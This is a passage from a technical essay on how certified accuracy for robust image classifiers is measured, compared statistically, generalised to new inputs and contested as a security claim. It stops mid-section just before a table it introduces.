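For the same pair of classifiers, an input needs a lower bound on p of at least 0.885 to be certified at a radius of 1.2. With 100,000 samples, the classifier with p = 0.9 has a bound of about 0.897 on every input, so its certified accuracy is 100%. With 1,000 samples, its bound is usually near 0.867, and only about 5% of its inputs pass, by luck. The constant classifier scores 50% in both cases. At a radius of 1.5, the constant classifier scores higher with any adequate number of samples, because p = 0.9 can never certify more than 1.28. Real classifiers have a spread of p values, so their scores change less abruptly, but two certified accuracies are comparable only if they were computed with the same n and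 α.

### Reporting the distribution of p

Sun and colleagues propose reporting how p is distributed over the test set by giving, for each threshold between 0.5 and 1, the share of test inputs whose true label has at least that probability under noise. Each probability is estimated from a large sample, such as 100,000 noise draws per input.

This works because certified accuracy is one point on that distribution. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) explains that a radius r corresponds to the probability Φ(r/σ), and that with unlimited samples, certified accuracy at r is the share of inputs with p above that probability. A limited sample raises the required probability. Sun and colleagues give the example of a radius of 0.5 at σ = 1, where an input needs p ≥ 0.69 with unlimited samples but about 0.81 with 100 samples and α = 0.01. In their CIFAR-10 network, 31.6% of test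 images pass the higher threshold, so they expect that to be the certified accuracy with 100 samples. They measured 36.5% with 100,000 samples and α = 0.001.

A reader can repeat this calculation for any radius, sample budget and α without running the network. The result predicts what CERTIFY would return on average, but certifying a particular input still requires sampling at the chosen settings. Sun and colleagues also show how to convert a published curve into the distribution if the curve was computed from many samples. At a single σ, the curve and the distribution contain nearly the same information, but the distribution's horizontal axis is in units of probability instead of distance. The distribution doesn't remove the dependence on σ, because p = 0.9 corresponds to a radius of 0.32 at σ = 0.25 and 1.28 at σ = 1.

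Under their proposal, one classifier is better than another at the same σ only if its share is at least as high at every threshold from 0.5 upwards. At σ = 0.5, for example, CAT-RS beats an earlier method, SmoothMix, at every threshold. Often, though, neither classifier is better. The network that Sun and colleagues trained at σ = 0.5 has the highest ACR of the methods they compared, but the lowest share at every threshold below 0.75.

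## Choosing the test points and stating the sampling error

Certified accuracy is an average over a finite set of images, so it depends partly on which images the author chooses to test. This is true for both deterministic and probabilistic verifiers.

### Which images papers certify

Papers on MNIST and CIFAR-10 normally certify all 10,000 test images, whereas Cohen and colleagues certified 500 from ImageNet. Li and colleagues also drew 500 images at random to compare smoothed classifiers, and they describe this as common practice. They drew 100 for their benchmark of deterministic verifiers.

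Computing time explains these choices. The deterministic benchmark allowed each verifier 60 seconds per image on each of 14 networks, so 100 images could take up to 23 hours per verifier. Running all 10,000 test images could take 97 days per verifier, or more than five years for the roughly 20 verifiers in the benchmark.

A subset can stand in for the full test set if the rule for choosing it is unrelated to how hard the images are. A random draw with a published seed meets this condition. Taking the first N images is riskier because the subset then depends on how the images are ordered. In MNIST, the first 5,000 test images are cleaner and easier than the last 5,000. If a program reads ImageNet's validation images class by class, with 50 images in each of 1,000 classes, the first 500 cover only ten classes. Taking every 100th image instead gives one image from each of 500 classes.

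Some authors certify only the images that the classifier labels correctly. This saves almost no time, since a verifier can discard a misclassified image after one run of the network. It also changes the denominator, so the result is the share of correctly classified images that are certified. The author has to multiply this share by clean accuracy to get certified accuracy.

Reporting certified accuracy as a share of correctly classified images, rather than of all test images, can reverse a ranking. At an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the MTL-IBP network that Mao and colleagues trained has a certified accuracy of 64.41%, and their IBP network has 55.99%. Dividing these figures by the networks' clean accuracies, 78.82% and 67.49%, gives 81.7% and 83.0%. The IBP network then ranks higher, although the verifier certified 842 fewer images for it.

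### The standard error

Suppose an author draws n test images independently from some population, and let p be the probability that a new image from that population is correctly labelled and certified. The measured certified accuracy then varies around p with a standard error of

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

About 95% of samples give a result within 1.96 standard errors of p. Cohen and colleagues report 49% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 on ImageNet. With 500 test points, the standard error is √(0.49 × 0.51/500), or 2.2 percentage points, so the margin is ±4.4 points.

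| Images certified | Margin near 50% | Margin near 10% or 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.8 points | ±5.9 points |
| 500 | ±4.4 points | ±2.6 points |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points | ±1.9 points |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 point | ±0.6 points |

Halving the margin takes four times as many images. Small accuracies have narrower margins in percentage points, but those margins are a larger fraction of the accuracy. The 12% that Cohen and colleagues report at radius 3.0 comes from about 60 certified images and has a margin of ±2.8 points, nearly a quarter of the reported figure.

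Certifying all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images gives the certified accuracy on that test set with no sampling error. A claim about new images of the same kind still has a sampling margin of ±1 point. With 500 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, the margin is practically the same for the full validation set as for new images, because the sample is only 1% of the set.

### From the sample to the population

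A certificate is a guarantee, so a reader may want a guaranteed minimum for the population instead of an approximate margin. The Clopper–Pearson method, which CERTIFY applies to noisy copies of one image, works equally well when the items counted are images. If k of n images are certified, the 95% lower bound p<sub>L</sub> is the solution of

$$\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}\,p_L^{\,i}\,(1-p_L)^{n-i}=0.05$$

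If 245 of 500 images are certified, we can be 95% confident that the classifier would correctly label and certify at least p<sub>L</sub> = 45.2% of images from the population. The same observed rate of 49% gives a bound of 40.4% with 100 images and 48.2% with 10,000. For a smoothed classifier, allowing for the 0.1% chance that a sampled certificate is false lowers the bound on true robust accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

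The exact method matters most when certified accuracy is near 0% or 100%. For the PGD-trained networks that had no certificates on ten images, the standard error formula gives a margin of zero, while the exact method gives an upper limit of 26%.

Both calculations assume that the images were drawn independently from the population of interest and were not used in producing the classifier. An interval computed from one test set cannot show whether results would be similar on images from another source.

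### Comparing two networks on the same images

Separate margins of error are a poor way to compare two networks tested on the same images, because networks tend to fail on many of the same images. Mao and colleagues counted how many of six networks, each trained by a different method, were certified on each CIFAR-10 test image at 2/255. None was certified on 2,350 images, and all six were certified on 4,311. If the networks' failures had been independent, the expected numbers would have been 35 and 507. An unusually hard test set therefore lowers all the scores but affects the differences between them much less.

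McNemar's test takes advantage of this by counting only the images on which two networks disagree. Let b be the number certified only for network A and c the number certified only for network B. If the networks are equally good, each disagreement is as likely to favour A as B, so the split should look like b + c tosses of a fair coin. When there are many disagreements, the difference is significant at the 5% level if

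$$\frac{|b-c|}{\sqrt{b+c}}>1.96$$

Suppose we test two networks on 1,000 images, with the following results.

| | B certified | B not certified |
|---|---|---|
| **A certified** | 916 | 23 |
| **A not certified** | 9 | 52 |

Network A has a certified accuracy of 93.9% and network B has 92.5%. If we treat the two figures as independent, the difference of 1.4 points has a margin of ±2.2 points and could easily be chance. The paired test uses only the 32 points on which the networks disagree. A is certified correct on 23 of them and B on 9. A fair coin would give a split at least this uneven only 2% of the time, so the evidence for A is fairly strong.

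The example scales down a real comparison in which Mao and colleagues used MTL-IBP to train a five-layer and a seven-layer network for MNIST at radius 0.3. Of 10,000 images, 746 were uncertified for the smaller network and 610 for the larger one, and 516 of these were uncertified for both. So 230 images were certified only for the larger network and 94 only for the smaller one. The difference in certified accuracy is 7.6 standard errors by the paired calculation and 3.8 by the unpaired one.

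Very small differences can remain insignificant even in a paired comparison. The counts for the six CIFAR-10 networks imply that a pair of them disagrees on about 1,500 images on average. With that many disagreements, one network must lead by at least 77 images, or 0.77 points, for the difference to be significant. The MTL-IBP network leads its closest rival by 20 images, which would be significant only if the two disagreed on no more than 104.

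Readers can't run McNemar's test from two published percentages, because the percentages don't show how often the networks disagree. They can run it if authors publish the outcome and test-set index of every image. With this information, readers can also compare networks from two papers that certify different subsets, using the images that the subsets share.

### Variation between training runs

McNemar's test compares two trained networks, but a paper's claims are usually about the methods that produced them. Training starts from random weights and processes the images in random order, so repeating it with another random seed produces a different network. Certifying more images does not reduce this variation.

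Mao and colleagues used one fixed seed for their main results and reported averages over three seeds in an appendix. At 2/255, the main result for MTL-IBP, which combines interval bounds with an attack during training, is 64.41%, while the three runs average 64.00% with a standard deviation of 0.37 points. For IBP, the main result is 55.99%, and the three runs average 55.32% with a standard deviation of 0.68 points. At 8/255, the methods score so closely that their ranking depends on the seed.

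| Training, CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | Main result | Mean of three runs | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTL-IBP | 35.41% | 35.23% | 0.18 |
| SABR | 35.34% | 34.97% | 0.62 |
| IBP | 35.28% | 34.99% | 0.28 |
| TAPS | 35.25% | 34.89% | 0.40 |
| STAPS | 35.11% | 35.32% | 0.25 |
| CROWN-IBP | 32.59% | 32.49% | 0.18 |

STAPS ranks fifth in the main results and first by average. Neither ranking of the top five means much, because three runs give only a rough average. A 95% interval for the mean of three runs extends about 2.5 standard deviations each way, or ±0.6 points for STAPS. CROWN-IBP is clearly behind the others at this radius.

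Reporting only the best run adds an upward bias. According to Mao and colleagues, earlier papers trained with three seeds and published only the best result. If results follow a bell curve, the best of three runs is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. With the standard deviation measured for IBP at 2/255, that adds almost 0.6 points.

Kaulen and colleagues had the same problem when searching for each method's Pareto front. Their search trained each configuration once, so a lucky run could put a mediocre configuration on the front. When they retrained the chosen configurations with three seeds, some were worse than others in both clean and certified accuracy. They therefore treat a difference from earlier results as significant only if it exceeds 0.5 points, the largest standard deviation they observed across three seeds. This threshold is lenient for comparing single runs,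 because if each result has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, two runs of equally good methods will differ by more than 0.5 points almost half the time. They will differ by more than about 1.4 points only 5% of the time.

### Tuning on the test set

The main results of Mao and colleagues show a sign of another bias. They include 30 certified accuracies, from six training methods at five combinations of dataset and radius, and 23 of these are higher than the corresponding average over three seeds. If the main seed were ordinary, about 15 would be expected, and 23 or more would occur by chance about 0.3% of the time. One would expect this pattern if Mao and colleagues chose the training settings that happened to work best with that seed on those test images, though a seed that is good for many methods could also produce it.

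Kaulen and colleagues cite that benchmark as an example of choosing hyperparameters by their results on the test set, which they call a "seemingly common practice" in certified training. Hyperparameters are settings the researcher fixes before training, such as the learning rate or the weight given to interval bounds. The network never trains on the test images, but they influence which network the paper reports. Some configurations will do well on those 10,000 images by luck, and the search is more likely to select them.

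Kaulen and colleagues call tuning on the test set clearly problematic, but they did it in their main experiments for comparability. They then repeated the search for CIFAR-10 with a random 20% of the training images as a validation set and certified the resulting networks on the test set. At 2/255, the front tuned on the test set dominated the front tuned on the validation set in every case. For each network on the validation-tuned front, the test-tuned front contained one that was at least as good in both clean and certified accuracy and better in at least one. At 8/255, this was almost always true. They conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated performance.

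The experiment establishes the direction of the difference, but Kaulen and colleagues show its size only in plots. Holding out 20% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images also leaves only 40,000 to train on, and the paper doesn't mention retraining the selected configurations on all 50,000. Networks usually improve with more data, so some of the gap may come from smaller training sets instead of inflated test results, and either could move the whole front.

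By a rough calculation, selection alone could add about 0.8 points. If two networks disagree on 1,500 of 10,000 images, as the six CIFAR-10 networks do on average, the choice of test images gives each network's score a standard deviation of about 0.27 points. Kaulen and colleagues tried 300 configurations per method, and the highest-scoring of 300 equally good configurations would land nearly 2.9 standard deviations above the average. Real configurations differ in quality, and those trained by the same method probably disagree on fewer images, so the actual inflation is likely to be smaller. A gap of well over a point would therefore suggest that the missing training data had a large effect.

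To separate the two causes, one could retrain the configurations chosen on the validation set, using all 50,000 images. If they caught up, the lack of data would have caused most of the gap. If they stayed behind, selection on the test set would be the likelier explanation. Researchers who report a certified accuracy should likewise choose the settings on held-out training images, retrain on the full training set with several seeds, and certify the test images only after all choices are final.

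An author who has tuned on the test set can still state a valid but weaker bound for the population. For 64.41% on 10,000 images, the usual 95% lower bound is 63.6%. If the author picked the best of 250 networks, about the most evaluations that Kaulen and colleagues attribute to the benchmark's search, each network's bound may fail with probability at most 0.05/250, which lowers the bound to 62.7%. This correction requires the author to fix all 250 configurations before seeing any test results, so it doesn't cover a search like that of Kaulen and colleagues, which uses earlier results to choose what to try next.

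## What the number says about inputs outside the test set

A certificate for a test image almost never covers an input outside the test set. Certified accuracy still supports a conclusion about how the classifier will do on such inputs on average.

### The inference that holds

Suppose future clean inputs x come from the same distribution as the test images. An attacker then adds to each a perturbation δ(x) of size at most ε in the stated norm. The attacker may know every weight in the network and may choose a different perturbation for every input. With y(x) for the true label, Mangal and colleagues prove that

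$$\Pr\bigl[F(x+\delta(x))=y(x)\bigr]\ \ge\ \Pr\bigl[F(x)=y(x)\ \text{and the verifier certifies } x \text{ at } \varepsilon\bigr]$$

The left side is the expected accuracy under attack, and the right side is the expected certified accuracy on new clean inputs. If the classifier labels x correctly and the verifier certifies it, x + δ(x) lies in the certified ball and receives the same, correct label. Every input that counts on the right therefore also counts on the left. The paper prints a strict inequality, but the two sides are equal if the attack succeeds on every uncertified input.

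The theorem assumes that the true label stays the same throughout the ball, and therefore that inputs of different classes lie at least 2ε apart. At radii where people see the label change, as they do for some MNIST digits at 0.3, the theorem guarantees only that the classifier keeps the label of the clean input.

The MTL-IBP network that Mao and colleagues trained for CIFAR-10 has a certified accuracy of 64.41% at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. If an attacker perturbs 10,000 new images of the same kind by up to 2/255, we should expect the network to label at least about 6,441 of them correctly, whatever the attack. The test set and the new batch are both samples, so the number of certifiable images in the batch could easily differ from 6,441 by 130.

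The other 3,559 test images consist of 2,118 that the network mislabels without any perturbation, 1,113 that the attack broke and 328 that remain undecided. The verifier's log identifies the certified test images, but for a new image, 64.41% is only a base rate, and nobody can tell from it which group the image belongs to.

The theorem also covers only an attacker who perturbs inputs without choosing them. Someone who can submit any photograph could try a few ordinary ones, find one that the network gets wrong, and submit it repeatedly. About one in five CIFAR-10 images would work unaltered. The network's accuracy on that person's submissions would be zero, but the certified accuracy would still be correct.

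### Why a new input needs its own certificate

The certificate for a test image covers a ball of radius 2/255 around it. A new photograph falls inside that ball only if each of its 3,072 colour values is within two steps, on the 0-to-255 scale, of the corresponding value in the test image, so in practice it would have to be a near-copy.

The certificates for the test images prove nothing about a new photograph. Generalizing from the test set to future inputs is a statistical inference, even when every certificate is a mathematical proof.

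Getting a guarantee for a new input requires running the verifier on it. Some systems do this for every prediction and decline to answer when the verifier finds no certificate, which makes speed a serious constraint. Mangal and colleagues think smoothing and linear relaxation require too much computation for this use. They recommend Lipschitz certificates, because most of the computation happens once, before any input arrives.

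Without the true label, a new certificate shows only that the prediction is stable. Published figures do put a limit on how often certified predictions are wrong. The MTL-IBP network mislabels 21.18% of clean test images. Even if the verifier could certify the wrong label on all of them, the share of certified predictions that are correct would be

$$\frac{64.41}{64.41+21.18}\approx 75\%$$

The real share is probably higher, since Wong and Kolter found that misclassified images tend to lie closer to the decision boundary. This calculation applies to clean inputs from the test distribution.

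### Certifying an input that may already be perturbed

A deployed classifier receives z = x + δ and has no access to x. Suppose the verifier proves that the label is constant within a distance R of z. The distance from z back to x is the size of δ, so if that size is at most R, the clean input lies inside the certified ball and

$$F(x)=F(z)$$

Mangal and colleagues conclude that z is not an adversarial example, meaning that the perturbation did not change the classifier's answer. An attacker may still have altered the image, and if the classifier mislabels x, it gives z the same wrong label.

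Conversely, if the perturbation changed the label, R must be smaller than the size of δ. Suppose a picture of a cat lies 0.5 from the boundary of the region that the classifier labels "dog", and an attacker moves it 1.2 straight across that boundary. The altered picture lies 0.7 inside the "dog" region, so an exact verifier will certify "dog" at any radius below 0.7. The certificate is valid because every input within that distance is labelled "dog". The original picture is 1.2 away, outside the ball. A receiver who assumed that perturbations never exceed 0.5 would wrongly conclude that the original was also labelled "dog".

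A perturbation can also reduce the radius that the receiver is able to certify. If x has a certified radius R(x), then z may be closer to the boundary, and for Lipschitz certificates its own radius is guaranteed to be only

$$R(z)\ \ge\ R(x)-\|\delta\|$$

The same inequality holds for smoothing if we ignore sampling error. A clean input needs a certified radius of 2ε to guarantee that the receiver can still certify it at ε after any attack of size ε. Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.5 has a certified accuracy of 46% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 and 37% at 1.0. Against an attacker limited to 0.5, it should label at least 46% of images correctly, but the receiver is guaranteed to be able to certify the attacked image at 0.5 for only 37%. A developer whose system acts only on certified predictions should therefore look up certified accuracy at twice the attacker's radius.

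### Robustness over all pairs of inputs

If separate certificates are so limited, one might prefer a single proof that covers every possible input. The natural requirement is that any two inputs within ε of each other receive the same label:

$$\|x-x'\|\le\varepsilon\ \Rightarrow\ F(x)=F(x')\qquad\text{for all } x,x'$$

This is the strict form of global robustness, equivalent to local robustness at every point of the input space. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber et al., 2026) classifies it as a 2-safety property, which means that refuting it takes two runs of the classifier. Local robustness is an ordinary safety property. Once we know that the classifier labels x "cat", a single run that labels a nearby input "dog" refutes it. A violation of global robustness consists of two runs, neither of which is wrong by itself, so a verifier has to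 reason about two unknown inputs at once.

No classifier that uses more than one label can satisfy the strict form on a connected domain. Suppose it labels a as a cat and b as a dog. On the straight line between them, place the points

$$x_k=a+\frac{k}{N}(b-a),\qquad k=0,1,\dots,N$$

with N large enough that neighbouring points are at most ε apart. Strict global robustness forces x<sub>0</sub> and x<sub>1</sub> to share a label, then x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub>, and so on to x<sub>N</sub>. It follows that a and b have the same label, which contradicts the starting assumption.

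The set of all images with values between 0 and 1 contains every such line. On a connected domain with a more complicated shape, the chain can bend. If small steps from a could not reach some part of the domain, that part would lie more than ε from every point they could reach, and the domain would not be connected.

Storing images as whole numbers from 0 to 255 does not avoid the problem. At a radius of 2/255, each step can change every colour value by up to two, so 128 steps can turn any digital image into any other. If the first and last images have different labels, the label must change at some step, and the images just before and after that step both violate the requirement.

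Most images in such a chain show nothing recognizable. If we require robustness only at natural photographs, and photographs of different classes are more than ε apart, no chain of small steps connects the classes and the argument fails. So 100% certified accuracy on a test set is possible in principle, even though robustness at every point of the input space is not.

*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) makes the global requirement achievable by adding a label ⊥, meaning the classifier declines to answer. Two inputs within ε of each other may then have different labels only if at least one of the labels is ⊥. A chain from the cats to the dogs therefore has to pass through a band of inputs labelled ⊥.

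Their networks, called GloRo Nets, compute a score for the extra label from Lipschitz bounds. Let K<sub>i</sub> be an upper bound on how much the score of class i can change per unit of distance in the input, and let j be the class with the highest score. The score for ⊥ is

$$f_\bot(x)=\max_{i\ne j}\bigl[f_i(x)+(K_i+K_j)\,\varepsilon\bigr]$$

The score for ⊥ is the highest score any other class could reach relative to class j if that class's score rose, and class j's fell, as fast as the bounds allow. If the top two classes score 1.9 and 1.3, the rest score lower, and K = 1 for every class, then at ε = 0.25 the score for ⊥ is 1.8, and the network answers because this is below 1.9. At ε = 0.35, the score for ⊥ is 2.0, which is above 1.9, so the network declines.

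Whenever the network gives an ordinary label, the underlying classifier is locally robust at that input with radius ε. It follows that if x and x′ are at most 2ε apart and both receive ordinary labels, those labels are the same, because the point halfway between them is within ε of each and must share its label with both.

The global guarantee holds for every input, including noise, but a network that always returned ⊥ would satisfy the definition and be useless. Leino and colleagues therefore also measure how often the network gives the correct ordinary label on clean test inputs, counting ⊥ as an error. This share is the certified accuracy of the underlying classifier at ε, and they report 63% on MNIST at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58.

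### What verifiers of global properties can prove

GloRo Nets have the guarantee built in. Proving a global property of an existing network is much harder, and recent verifiers check weaker versions of the requirement.

Athavale and colleagues restrict the property to confident predictions. Confidence is the largest value after softmax, a function that turns scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. In their symmetric version, two inputs within ε must have the same label if the confidence is above a threshold τ at both. An older, asymmetric version requires the same label if the confidence is above τ at either. Confidence is usually low near a decision boundary, so the chain argument no longer rules the property out.

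The TwoSafe tool bounds the two executions together. It describes the possible values at each layer with zonotopes, which are sets of points reached from a centre by bounded moves along fixed directions. It represents the two inputs as a shared point plus a separate offset for each, with every coordinate of an offset at most ε/2. This produces exactly the pairs in the chosen region that differ by at most ε.

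TwoSafe also tracks the difference between the two executions, because bounding each one separately is too imprecise. In a toy example, separate bounds allow the outputs of two identical runs to differ by up to 1, while tracking the difference shows that they are equal. The tool then uses linear programming to check whether two confident predictions can disagree. If they can't, the property holds. If they might, the tool tests any candidate pair on the real network, or splits the problem and tries again, for up to two hours.

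The table gives the lowest threshold at which TwoSafe proved each version. The lowest threshold tested was 0.6.

| Network's task | Inputs | ReLU neurons | ε | Asymmetric | Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting bar exam results | 4 | 7 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Classifying particles at CERN | 16 | 80 | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Avoiding aircraft collisions | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Recognising activity from sensors | 561 | 500 | 0.001 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
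| Recognising activity from sensors | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.9 |

TwoSafe found a real violation of the symmetric property for the activity network at ε = 0.01 and τ = 0.6. This is a large advance over the earlier method, which had handled networks with at most 15 ReLU neurons. The CIFAR-10 networks of Mao and colleagues are still far larger, with roughly 230,000 neurons.

"Global" also means throughout a region that the user chooses. This region is the whole normalised input range for the activity network, but a smaller box for the aircraft network, with three of the five inputs limited to narrow intervals. The proof also doesn't establish how many realistic inputs reach the threshold. A network whose confidence never exceeds τ satisfies both versions automatically.

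Another approach bounds how much an output can change. In *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) verify that whenever two inputs in a chosen box differ by at most ε in ℓ∞, a given output differs by at most a fixed amount β. The method is intended for control systems such as adaptive cruise control, where similar conditions should produce similar commands. A network can satisfy this condition without being constant, because its output may change by up to β at each step along a chain of inputs spaced at most ε apart.

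Their tool, SABRE, is sound but incomplete. It uses branch and bound, splitting on the difference between a neuron's values in the two runs. When the input to a ReLU is larger by d in one run, its output is larger by between 0 and d, so fixing the sign of the difference removes much of the looseness in the bound. Fukuda and colleagues tested SABRE on 817 problems involving aircraft control, digits, traffic signs and CIFAR-10 images, and report that it solved more of them than methods that split on individual neurons.

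A bound of this kind can also certify new inputs for a classifier. If no score can move by more than β within distance ε, any input whose top score leads by more than 2β keeps its label throughout the part of its ball that lies in the box. The proof takes a lot of computation but is done only once, and each new input then needs only one run of the network. We again need certified accuracy to tell whether many inputs have such a lead.

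### When inputs come from another distribution

A certificate is equally valid for a blurred image, a foggy one or pure noise. But the kind of input affects how often the verifier succeeds and how often the label is correct, so certified accuracy on new kinds of input can differ from the expected value even though every certificate still holds.

If 90% of future inputs resemble the CIFAR-10 test set and we know nothing about the rest, the guaranteed part of the expected accuracy under attack falls from 64.41% to 0.9 × 64.41%, or 58.0%. We would have to certify a sample of the remaining inputs to estimate how much they add.

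One measurement suggests that certified robustness can fall sharply on inputs unlike those in the test set. *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions* (2021) tested smoothed classifiers on CIFAR-10-C, a set of artificially corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Their average certified radius fell by up to 56% on corruptions of low to middle frequency, which alter broad areas of a picture more than its fine detail. Certified accuracy must therefore have fallen at some radii, but the 56% is not the drop at any particular radius.

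Mao and colleagues measured the ordinary accuracy of networks trained for MNIST at radii of 0.1 and 0.3, and of a network trained in the standard way, on MNIST-C, which contains 15 kinds of corruption that none of the networks had been trained on. They then divided each network's accuracy on the corrupted images by its accuracy on clean ones.

By this measure, certified training often helped. According to the paper's summary, it improved on standard training for every corruption except changed brightness, but the effect varied widely. Certified training did better than adversarial training on images reduced to their edges but worse on images with an added stripe. Results on CIFAR-10-C were consistent with these.

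The most useful finding for leaderboard readers is that the ranking by certified accuracy did not correlate strongly with the ranking by accuracy on corrupted images. A network with higher certified accuracy than another at ε = 0.3 may therefore have lower accuracy on images corrupted by fog. The experiment measured accuracy without an attacker, so it does not show how many corrupted images a verifier could certify.

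Some certificates address changes of distribution. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (2022) bounds how much accuracy can differ between the original distribution and a shifted one. The method randomly shifts each input image before classifying it, and its guarantees cover changes in the colour, hue, brightness and saturation of CIFAR-10 images. These guarantees apply to average accuracy. They also require the developer to specify the kind of shift in advance, and few developers can list every way their inputs will change.

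### Uneven coverage across classes

Even without a distribution shift, certified accuracy can be much lower for some classes than the average over the test set. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images in each of ten classes. A certified accuracy of 64.41% could in principle come from certifying every image in six classes, 44% of a seventh and none in the other three.

Real differences between classes are smaller, but they follow a pattern. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020) applied randomized smoothing to CIFAR-10 and computed certified error for each class at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. Cats and dogs had high error both with and without the adversary, while cars and ships had relatively low error. The paper also found this order in networks trained on attacked images.

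There is more evidence about adversarial training, where researchers measure accuracy under attack. *GF-Score* (2026), which proposes scoring robustness class by class, cites an earlier finding that this accuracy can vary by more than 30 percentage points between classes.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) found such gaps between classes across datasets, architectures and training settings, and adversarial training seemed to widen them. It attributed the gaps partly to some classes sharing features, as cats and dogs do. Giving the weak classes more weight in training lowered overall accuracy or robustness. The class-wise evaluation in *GF-Score* shows the gaps without changing the network.

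Class-wise figures also let a reader adjust for a different mix of classes. If class k makes up a share π<sub>k</sub> of future inputs and has a certified accuracy of CA<sub>k</sub>, the expected certified accuracy is

$$\sum_k \pi_k\,\mathrm{CA}_k$$

provided that the images within each class stay the same in kind. Suppose cats and dogs each have a certified accuracy of 40% and the other eight classes each have 70.5%. On a balanced test set, the average is 64.4%. In an application where cats and dogs make up 60% of the images, it is 52.2%. A paper that reports only the average gives its readers no way to make this correction. With 1,000 test images per class, each class-wise figure has a margin of up to about 3 points.

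### Whether certificates make a model secure

Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness does not yet imply security, and that current guarantees may provide "more security theater than actual security". Their main argument is that a certified radius bounds the distance to the nearest adversarial example, as papers often describe it, only if the input is clean and its label correct. Researchers can check both conditions on a test set, but a deployed system cannot check them for the inputs it receives. Without that knowledge, the radius bounds only the distance to the nearest input that the model labels differently. If an attacker has already altered the input so that the model misclassifies it, that nearest input may be one the model classifies correctly.

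Manipulated inputs can also have certificates, so a certificate does not show whether anyone has tampered with the input. Cullen and colleagues give the example of a constant classifier, for which every input has a certificate.

This is compatible with the theorem of Mangal and colleagues that a certified input is not an adversarial example, because the theorem assumes that the perturbation is no larger than the certified radius. In the cat example, the attacker moved the picture by 1.2, but the certified radius was only 0.7. Cullen and colleagues accept that the prediction stays constant if the attacker stays within the certified radius, though they add that it may still be wrong. The disagreement is about whether a defender can assume that the attacker stays within the radius, since the defender can't tell from a received image how far it has been moved.

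A certificate might be useful evidence even if it proves less than its name suggests. Mangal and colleagues cite work on vision systems in which models trained for robustness tended to be more accurate on inputs where they were locally robust. Cullen and colleagues say that manipulated inputs may have smaller certified radii because they tend to lie near decision boundaries, but they call this a heuristic without theoretical backing. They consider only the absence of a certificate to be reliable information. Their caution is reasonable where an attacker can adapt, because a correlation observed on natural images may not hold once the attacker chooses perturbations large enough to get a certificate for the wrong class.

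They also warn that certificates can help an attacker. An attacker who sees a published radius of 0.6 knows that no smaller perturbation will work, and can begin the search there. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. This would help most when the attacker can only query the model, because someone who has the weights can compute the certificates themselves.

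Cullen and colleagues consider two objections to their position. The first is that any improvement in robustness makes a model more secure, even if the protection is incomplete. They agree, but expect the word "guarantee" to create a false sense of safety. The second is that certification is still basic research for technical users, who can be expected to know its limits. They answer that people without that background will also rely on the claims, so researchers should state the limits clearly. They base their prediction that users will become complacent on reasoning and a comparison with privacy guarantees, and they call for research on how people understand such claims.

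Supporters of certification compare it with defences tested only against known attacks. Mangal and colleagues say that certification ends the contest between attackers and defenders, provided that attackers stay within the norm bound. They acknowledge that few practitioners have adopted certified defences and that the research's practical impact remains unclear.

The objection about manipulated inputs does not invalidate certified accuracy itself, which researchers compute on clean images with known labels. It applies when a company cites that figure as evidence that each certified answer its deployed model gives is trustworthy. To support that claim, the company would need a reason to believe that attackers cannot change an input by more than ε, such as a physical limit on what they can alter, and a separate estimate of how often certified answers are correct on its own inputs.

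## Comparing training methods at one radius

One certified accuracy per method does not show which training method is best, even if every method uses the same test set, norm and radius. Each method has settings that trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy, but papers usually report one network per method and radius. For CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, Kaulen and colleagues used SABR to train one network with 81.96% clean and 64.11% certified accuracy, and another with 80.15% clean and 64.44% certified accuracy. The second network would rank higher in a table of certified accuracies, although many users would prefer the first.

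### Four methods and their settings

IBP training minimises an interval bound on the worst-case loss. The setting κ weights the ordinary loss on clean images, so a larger κ favours clean accuracy.

CROWN-IBP training uses the tighter CROWN-IBP bound in the loss. It also has the setting κ, and a second setting, β, that divides the weight between this bound and the plain interval bound.

SABR runs an attack to find a point in the ball where the loss is high, then applies interval bounds only to a small box around that point. Its setting τ is the width of the box as a fraction of the ball's width, and a smaller box tends to give higher clean accuracy.

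In MTL-IBP, the setting α divides the weight between the loss under attack and the interval loss:

$$\mathcal L=(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal L_{\text{attack}}+\alpha\,\mathcal L_{\text{interval}}$$

A smaller α favours clean accuracy, and Mao and colleagues set it to 0.01 on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and to 0.5 at 8/255.

When Mao and colleagues reduced the role of interval bounds in SABR and MTL-IBP at 2/255, clean and certified accuracy initially rose together, because the bounds had constrained the network more than necessary. Past a certain point, clean accuracy kept rising while certified accuracy fell steeply. Authors have to pick a network along this curve, and the choice varies between papers. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the original MTL-IBP paper maximised the sum of clean and certified accuracy, CTBench maximised certified accuracy alone, and most other papers do not state their criterion.

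### Re-running every method with the same code

Mao and colleagues built CTBench because papers often copied the results of older methods from earlier publications, which had used other verifiers and training schedules. They implemented six methods in one code base and used each to train the same seven-layer convolutional network, tuning the settings of every method and certifying all the networks with the same verifier. They also corrected errors in how earlier code handled batch normalisation, which rescales values inside the network using statistics of the current batch of images. Some of that code changed these statistics partway through a training step.

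The table compares the certified accuracies of IBP and MTL-IBP as earlier papers reported them with the results from CTBench.

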